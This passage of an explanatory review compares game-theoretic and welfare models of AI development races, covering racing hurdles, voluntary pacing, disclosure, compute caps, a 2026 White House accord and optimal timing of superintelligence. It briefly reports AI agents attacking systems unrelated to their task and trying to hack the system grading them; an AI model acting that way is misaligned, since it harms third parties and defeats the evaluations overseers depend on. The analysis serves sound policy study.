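In return, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by only V/3, because the other two companies carry on as before. All three benefit from that fall, but the company counts only its own benefit. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%, or 8.3% after rounding. Gan calls this the racing hurdle and divides it into three parts:

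| Part of the hurdle | Formula | % a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard that the company doesn't count | (N − 1)·r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ·(N − 1)·π | 7.50 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the 0.075 from the odds, and π, which equals one half, is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

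A common rule moves all three companies together, so none of them gains or loses a place in the contest. All of V counts, and the only loss from delay is the discounting. Under the rule that is best for the companies jointly, they keep slowing down until V has dropped to 0.25%, whereas the threshold when they race is 33 times as high.

Gan infers the 7.5 rather than measuring it. Gan assumes that racing companies have a research share of one half, at which V is 8.3%, and attributes to the contest whatever the other two parts can't explain. The calculation therefore shows how much a head start would have to be worth for companies to race this fast.

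### How far each remedy slows the race

These are the main results, together with two hypothetical races that show what each force contributes:

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% for the others | 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
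| Race in which each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if this is done first, but only 39% if companies already count all the hazard they create. The contest and the undercounting of hazard multiply each other's effects, because a company that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. Whether competition for the prize causes most of the danger therefore depends on which cause is removed first.

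When one company slows down alone, it removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard, which lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to 61%. Its rivals' response lowers it further, to 57%. With one competitor out of the contest, each rival has about an even chance of the prize, and a month's lead is worth slightly less to them. Their hurdle drops to about 7.5%, and they reduce their research from 50% to 35%. The rivals in this model therefore don't speed up when the company slows down, but the total reduction is still only 27% of what the common rule achieves. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

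The common rule without a time limit is less extreme than it looks. Computing power grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, so 0.06% of it at the end is more than the company's entire stock at the start. But the result relies on companies doubling their computing power every six months for almost six years while using hardly any of it to build better models. Investors might not fund that, and if computing power grew more slowly, the same research share would take much longer to reach the finish. Twelve extra months is closer to what governments might agree to, and in that case the rule leaves a 47% probability of disaster.

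Any such rule would need enforcement, because a company that secretly speeds up while the others obey it improves its odds of winning the prize. At the agreed speed, the hazard that the company takes into account is tiny compared with that gain.

Gan also tries requiring more safety research instead of less speed:

| Safety share imposed on each company | Research share when racing | Probability of disaster when racing | Probability under a common rule on research |
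|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Companies offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. Something similar happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive. At an unchanged speed, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 63%, but companies raise their research share to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%.

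Gan stresses how far these results are from the common rule. Yet a 25% safety share lowers the probability by 21 percentage points, which is more than one company achieves by almost stopping its research. The model also probably overstates the offsetting. Its companies are willing to put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into research, leaving none for customers, because their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers. A real company that had to pay its bills would have less room to speed up.

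One surprising remedy is for every company to publish all its capability findings immediately. They then all work from the same frontier, so research can't give anyone a head start and the contest disappears. Each company's research also changes everyone's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion, so a company deciding how much to contribute weighs the danger against the time saved just as the industry as a whole would. The companies slow to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit.

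This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A delay before publishing restores part of the head start, and companies that keep some research private have a reason to hurry again. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan treats the danger as AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the result does not account for people who would use published methods to cause harm on purpose. For a government worried about misuse, that risk could easily outweigh the benefit.

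### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
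- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work as intended
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the reports

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord's only statement on legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US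 AI accord*. It also doesn't set any penalties.

Gan concludes that the accord "will not slow the race". In the model, the racing hurdle depends on the discount rate, the number of companies, the size of the prize and the value of a head start. The accord changes none of these, and each company remains free to choose its research share. With safety effort unchanged, the equilibrium stays at a 50% research share and 18 months. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company could still choose its speed.

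The accord could make AI safer even if this conclusion is right. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of disaster would drop to 54%, although the companies would race faster. Gan doesn't estimate how much safety effort the accord will produce.

It also follows from how the model represents the accord, which leaves out some ways the accord's terms could affect speed. Companies have promised to fix the problems their auditors find, and fixing a dangerous AI model may mean delaying its successor. In Gan's model, audits take no time. If they delayed all the companies by one month, the probability of disaster would fall by about two percentage points, so the omission matters only if serious findings lead to long delays. Controls that stop an AI model from breaking into other systems would directly reduce the danger at a given capability. Gan could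 represent this as a lower state hazard but doesn't do so.

The regular meetings are harder to assess. They could eventually produce a common limit on speed, though competition law might hinder this. They could also let each company learn how fast the others are moving. In Gan's model that knowledge would change nothing, because a company chooses its research share once and can't revise it when a rival pulls ahead or slows down.

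## Modelling rivals who watch each other: when firms slow down without a rule

A company that can change its speed at any time can slow down, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. This ability to respond could make a race worse, because no company wants to let a rival pull ahead. It could also let companies restrain each other without a government rule. That possibility became more important when the heads of several AI companies began saying they wanted to slow down.

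### The call to pace the frontier

The letter asking Washington for tools to slow AI development appeared on 28 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by the next day more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk slowing down alone.

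Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for urgency: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

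According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access and wrote that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption from competition law. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reported that Elon Musk suggested competitors review each other's models before release and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry standards body. But President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wanted to slow the race, was winning it.

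### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace with nobody enforcing it. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so with time measured in years, one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1.

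There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate that stays constant or rises with the distance. This is state hazard, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

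e^(αA − βB).

Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Two of these assumptions favour restraint. Safety improves at rate g whatever the firms do, so waiting always helps, and both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Another assumption, that the firms ignore the harm a disaster does to everyone else, makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they counted some of this harm.

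### Racing and pacing

The racing strategy is to go at full speed in every situation. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- Tied firms race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, and if they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses the best moment to stop and let its rival catch up, or races forever if that pays more.

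Whether firms stick to these strategies depends on how the hazard compares with two cut-offs. A firm that alone slows from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains (1 − g)β, so slowing together reduces each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β).

| Hazard | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing and pacing |
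| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

### A worked example

In this example, the discount rate r is 0.10 a year, profit growth α − β is 0.05 when both firms advance at full speed, and g = 0.5. The hazard λ is constant above the threshold, and both firms start at the threshold.

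If they pace, their profits grow by 2.5% a year without danger. The value of all future profits, as a multiple of this year's, is

P = 1/(0.10 − 0.025) = 13.3.

If they race, profits grow by 5% a year until a disaster ends them:

R = 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + λ).

The two are equal when λ is 0.025 a year. This is also the lower cut-off, because at any smaller hazard either firm would do better by breaking away and racing forever.

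The upper cut-off is the hazard above which a firm that is ahead on the threshold would slow down even against a rival that never does. Calculating it requires α itself, not just the difference between α and β. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.03, the upper cut-off is 0.04.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
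| 0.01 | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing | 10% |
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 13.3 | Racing | 18% |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 13.3 | Either | 26% |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 13.3 | Pacing | 39% |

A moderately dangerous technology can therefore be worse for the public than a very dangerous one, because firms fail to restrain themselves exactly when the risk is large for society but tolerable for shareholders. At a hazard of 2% a year, the firms race and the chance of disaster within ten years is 18%, whereas at 5% they have reason to pace and can avoid the danger altogether.

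Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not slow down from every starting point. With these numbers and a hazard of 3%, tied firms above the threshold wait only if safety will catch up in less than about 15 months. At a hazard of 5%, they wait if it will catch up within 4.6 years. If catching up would take longer than these limits, they race forever, even in the "pacing only" zone. Anyone who wants companies to restrain themselves therefore has a reason to act before capability gets far ahead of safety.

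The leader also has to accept losing its lead, because the follower keeps racing until they are level. At a hazard of 3%, a leader on the threshold accepts this only if its lead is less than about 2.6 years of full-speed work. In this model, slowing down without a rule doesn't preserve anyone's lead, whereas Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing would preserve both companies' commercial advantage and the American lead.

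The example also shows that the benefit of pacing depends on knowing the threshold. If both firms slightly overestimate it and pace themselves just above the real one, they face the full 3% annual hazard, the same as if they had raced, despite giving up half their growth. Such mistakes would be less harmful if the hazard started near zero and rose gradually.

### Why the model can't say which equilibrium will occur

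Between the cut-offs, each firm races if it expects its rival to race no matter what, and paces if it expects its rival to pace. With the same parameters and a hazard of 3%, the chance of disaster over ten years is 26% if both firms race and zero if both pace. The model does not determine which expectation the firms will have, so an analyst who reports only one outcome has chosen it by assumption. Better estimates of α, β or g will not resolve this if they still place the firms between the cut-offs.

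Fudenberg and Koh show how racing can persist even though both firms would prefer to pace. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival caught up and then resume racing. Against a rival that always races, it would earn 0.3396 per unit of current profit this way, compared with 0.3448 if it raced from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but the firm would give up its lead for a short period of safety.

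In this middle zone, each firm does better by pacing if the other will too, so the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing would always be the better choice. Axios used that label for the companies' situation, and a forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects it. A believable joint commitment could be enough in the middle zone, without fines, but below the lower cut-off it would need enforcement.

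Firms can also respond to each other's past behaviour. For example, both could pace until one breaks away, then race forever. If the hazard is not above the upper cut-off, this threat can sustain pacing exactly when pacing is at least as good for them as racing, which again gives the lower cut-off of 0.025. The threat is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium. But if one firm mistook its rival's progress for a sign that it had broken away, the restraint would end for good.

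More elaborate cooperation is not always safer, because firms can cooperate to share the profits from risk. When capability is profitable enough (α above r + λ), firms in the middle zone can earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that at low hazards, racing is the only outcome from a tie on the threshold even when firms can use strategies like these, provided r + λ is larger than (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example, that limit is 0.146, but r + λ is only 0.12 at a hazard of 2%, so the proof doesn't rule out other outcomes there.

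Governments could still change which zone the firms are in. Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lets a firm that keeps to the threshold grow faster. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cut-off from 0.025 to 0.01 and the other from 0.04 to 0.016, so at a hazard of 3% only pacing remains. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies partly offset better safety research by racing faster. The models differ because Gan's companies have no safe speed to return to, so better safety research only makes a given speed less dangerous.

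### Capabilities that rivals can't see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the new capability earns nothing, creates no danger and stays invisible to the rival. (The assumption about danger is doubtful, because the agents in the incident that alarmed Amodei were trying to hack the system that was grading them.)

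A firm that abandons pacing can now race for a time L before its rival notices. This gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because both firms race from then on. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, so between the cut-offs firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the example, they can sustain it with a lag of up to about 11 months at a hazard of 2.6%, and up to 5.2 years at 3%. From 4% upwards they can sustain it with any lag, although racing remains an equilibrium whenever there is a lag.

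The five-year limit depends on the mild rivalry in the example. Suppose α is 0.50 and β is 0.45. Joint progress still raises profits by 5% a year, so the comparison between racing and pacing is unchanged. But a lead is worth far more, and at a hazard of 3% the longest lag at which pacing can last falls from 5.2 years to about three and a half months. Anyone applying the model to real companies therefore needs to know how much a lead is worth, which they can't infer from industry-wide profit growth.

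Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. This supports Amodei's first step, in which evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. But to shorten the lag, they would also have to tell rivals, directly or through a regulator, when a company was moving faster than agreed.

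### More companies, more compute and a public project

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their results don't show whether a third would make pacing harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Gan finds the same pattern, with a 53% probability of catastrophe for two racing companies, 75% for three and 81% for four or five.

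Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it. It also suggests that their calls for regulation, even if sound, have a self-interested motive, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

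The critical number of firms matters for limits on compute, the computing power that AI developers use. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With many firms, they also make it more dangerous, but with few firms they can make it safer, because each firm can put resources into both speed and safety. A cap on compute would therefore delay AGI, but the AGI that eventually arrived could be less dangerous if there are many firms and more dangerous if there are few.

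*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper compute on safety depends instead on whether extra compute raises safety or performance faster. Subsidizing one developer often makes the race safer if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more careful.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-sponsored developer that puts safety before speed can offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful. But it also adds a competitor, which usually raises the risk in the same model. The benefit therefore depends on the project staying cautious when it falls behind, which would be hard for a government that believes "whoever wins AI wins".

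They also find that if a firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle zone, whether a rival slows down depends on what it expects. The commitment has no effect on a firm that will race regardless.

### Races between states

Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Models built for states concentrate more on hostility and secrecy. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states choose how much performance to give up for safety. If their net performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

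e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. In their main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9 out of 1. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. Disclosure had the opposite effect with Sputnik, which revealed that the two countries were close, and the Americans rushed to launch a satellite of their own. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off a race.

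These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate its predictions, and m can't be measured directly. The missile case is also mainly about how many weapons each side built, whereas the model is about states cutting corners on safety.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose once whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is nearly as capable as the leader, it may gamble on an unsafe version, and catching up would then reduce the shared risk. Export controls that keep a hostile rival only slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead.

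Fudenberg and Koh's model can't produce that danger. Their follower always races, but only the more capable firm's technology creates a hazard, so a reckless follower is harmless until it takes the lead. A regulator worried about careless imitators shouldn't rely on their result.

### Where the models agree and conflict

| Question | Results | Assumption behind the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Does transparency make the race safer? | Yes for Fudenberg and Koh, and for Gan if companies publish everything at once. For Emery-Xu and colleagues, only if small leads are not decisive. Never for Armstrong and colleagues. | Whether rivals can respond later, whether they can use what they learn, and how much luck decides the winner |
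| Do more firms make it more dangerous? | Yes for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan. Sometimes the reverse for Armstrong and colleagues. | Whether firms are alike or differ in capability |
| Do compute limits make it safer? | In crowded industries for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If performance gains more from compute than safety does for *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Yes in an extension of Fudenberg and Koh. | Whether safety work needs the same compute |

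The models disagree about transparency partly because they assume companies disclose different things. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms reveal their progress, which lets a rival respond to cheating. In Gan's, companies share the findings themselves, which removes the head start. In the one-off races of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, knowledge about rivals can't support a threat, because there is no later round in which to carry it out. Two companies that compete repeatedly in the same market are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, while states racing for a single decisive weapon are closer to the one-off races.

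The models of today's industry mostly agree on the effect of the number of firms. The exception in Armstrong and colleagues' race model depends on teams differing greatly in strength, so it matters little for a few laboratories with similar capabilities.

Suppose a cap on compute lowers the top speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model from 1 to 0.75 but leaves safety progress, g, at 0.5. The cut-offs become (0.75 − g)(α − β) and (0.75 − g)α, or 0.0125 and 0.02 in the example. At a hazard of 3%, the cap rules out racing and leaves only pacing, where previously either was possible. But if safety researchers need the same chips and g also falls by a quarter, to 0.375, the cut-offs are 0.019 and 0.03. The hazard is then at the upper cut-off, where racing is still an equilibrium. A regulator considering a cap would therefore need to know how much safety research depends on the restricted compute, and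 might want to exempt that research.

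## Defining societal benefit in a model

A cap on compute that makes an AI race safer may also delay new medicines. To judge whether the cap is good or bad overall, a modeller needs a welfare measure, a formula that combines gains and losses into a single number. The modeller has to decide whose gains and losses count, how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich, how much less a benefit is worth if it arrives later, and how bad it would be if everyone died. Analysts who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about a rule because they make these choices differently.

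### Whose payoffs the race models add up

The race models count only the companies in the race:

- Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of the developers.
- Gan adds up what the companies have at stake at the end of the takeoff period.
- Fudenberg and Koh use each firm's discounted profits up to the moment when a disaster ends them.

None of them includes consumers' gains or bystanders' losses. Fudenberg and Koh can reasonably leave these out because they are predicting what companies will do, and a company may well ignore everyone else. But a judgment of the result should include them. Gan acknowledges that these gains and losses make the common rule that is best for the companies differ from the social optimum.

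Gan's formula helps to show which omissions matter. The companies' joint payoff is

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (the companies' total stake),

where H is the cumulative hazard, T the month of arrival and r the discount rate. If consumers gain only from the finished technology, counting them just makes the last term larger, and the best speed stays the same. What people already have is different, because a catastrophe would destroy it but a delay doesn't postpone it. Suppose it is worth as much as the finished technology. The best rule would then keep slowing development until another month of delay removed only 0.125% of hazard, instead of 0.25%.

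In the short DSAIR race, counting bystanders' losses can make safe development better for society than unsafe development. At s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.1, ignoring the small terms, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each per round and two safe ones earn 50 each. Safe development becomes better once bystanders' losses from a disaster exceed 175 per round for each developer, which totals about 2.3 times the prize over the whole race.

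Counting more people doesn't always favour caution, however. Suppose users gain nine times as much from the technology as its developers do, and lose that gain in a disaster. Before bystanders' losses, safe development is then worth 500 and unsafe development 675, so safe development is better overall only if a disaster costs bystanders more than 1,750 per developer. A modeller can make these choices visible by reporting the results for developers, users and bystanders separately before adding them up.

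### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Economists who study growth start from everyone's consumption instead of companies' profits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how much risk of human extinction faster growth would justify. Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g = 10% and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

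δ · v(c) < g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

As people get richer, v rises, and at some point they should stop. How soon depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through. With a risk of 1% a year, Jones finds:

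| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, people should stop at once in all three cases, because 2% times 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%. At γ = 1, raising the yearly risk by one percentage point therefore changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to a ban. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

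A second version calculates a cut-off, the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking, so it doesn't need a yearly risk. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may also halve, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
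|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. A year's wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's average is 1, so the average American already has 6 out of a possible 7. Infinite consumption would add the remaining 1, but ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway, in discounted terms. The net gain is therefore 0.5 out of 7, or 7.1%, which is the largest risk worth taking.

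Longer lives matter much more because extra years don't run into this ceiling. Years of life are also what extinction takes away. Jones finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. At higher values, the case for taking large risks depends almost entirely on medical advances that extend life, and a forecast of rapid growth does little to support it.

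Jones leaves out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) added it in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, but the code that produced the post's table of best pauses stopped at local optima. A correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses are worthwhile after all.

### When a better technology should spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it happens after 20 years on average. A sector using the new technology at that point suffers damage of one to five times its output and has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. For instance, schools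 might be unable to drop chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. The 20% chance falls to 8% after 20 such years and to 3% after 40. This learning only shows whether the technology was dangerous in the first place. It doesn't make the technology safer, as safety knowledge does in Gan's model.

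With both technologies equally good at the start, a sector should switch when

q − 1 > μλη · [1/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)·q/(ρ − g_N)].

Here q is the new technology's output relative to the old one's, so the left side is the immediate gain. The right side is the expected loss, which is the present value of what the sector would lose multiplied by the current chance that the technology is dangerous (μ), the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike (λ = 0.05) and the chance of being stuck (η = 0.5). The discount rate ρ is 4%, the old technology grows at g_O = 2%, and δ is the damage as a multiple of output. The table applies the condition to two growth rates for the new technology, g_N.

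| | g_N = 2.6% | g_N = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of damage that starts at 1 a year | 71 | 500 |
| Least harmful sector switches after | 18 years | 9 years |
| Most harmful sector switches after | 43 years | 59 years |

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that when damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Improvement increases the harm the technology can do as well as its benefits, so being unable to stop using it gets worse every year. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them. In sectors where damage is smaller than output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

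How long to wait also depends on how quickly a danger would reveal itself. At the lower growth rate, the most harmful sector could switch after 21 years instead of 43 if a disaster would strike after five years on average instead of 20. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this learning happens however few sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, they learn little by waiting, and a trial in a few sectors would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case to future work.

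Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and perhaps in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The ideal remedy is a tax equal to the expected damage that each company ignores. In one of the paper's examples, a company in the most harmful sector bears 2.2 of the 5 units of damage. The starting tax is then 99% of the sector's output at the lower growth rate and almost seven times its output at the higher one, which amounts to a ban.

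A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. Regulators could instead let low-damage sectors adopt freely and bar the others from adopting until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as support for the EU AI Act's approach of regulating high-risk uses more strictly, but add that regulators should update the rules as they learn.

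Their model leaves out the possibility that uncertainty about future rules discourages invention. Gans (2024), a different economist from Gan, cites a study of medical implants, in which patenting fell by 35% after a court case raised the prospect of wider liability.

 

### The best timing for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so going without superintelligence is not safe for them. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

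People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

The choice is less extreme if safety work reduces the risk over time. Rearranged, Bostrom's formula gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

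(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ = 1/40 is today's death rate, m₁ = 1/1,400 is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch once it is down to 18.6%. If it halves every year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4%. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
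|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Gan's model supports nearly the opposite policy, because a late pause there leaves a dangerous system in place for longer, whereas an undeployed system adds no danger in Bostrom's main version. The disagreement is therefore about whether a company can safely contain a finished system, and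 has little to do with welfare.

Bostrom does not present these results as policy advice, and lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret military programmes. Critics still worry about how people will use the results. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent. In the forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more plausible overall view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

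### Discounting

Modellers discount future benefits for several reasons: people may die before receiving them, may be richer by then, or may care less about what comes later. Bostrom models death separately, so the 3% rate represents only the last reason, known as pure time preference.

Whether a higher discount rate favours speed or caution depends on the model and its assumptions. It makes Fudenberg and Koh's firms more inclined to race. In Jones's model, it raises the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but lowers it if AI also makes them live longer. In Bostrom's model, it delays the launch if superintelligence only lengthens life, but brings it forward if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

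The choice of discount rate can also reverse a headline result. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, which uses a rate of 4%, the most harmful sector should switch to the new technology after 43 years if the technology grows at 2.6%, and after 59 years if it grows at 3.8%. With a discount rate of 5%, it should switch after 36 and 32 years respectively, so faster growth no longer means a longer wait. Their proofs still hold, because they allow faster growth to speed up adoption early on, but the large gap between 43 and 59 years arises because 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate.

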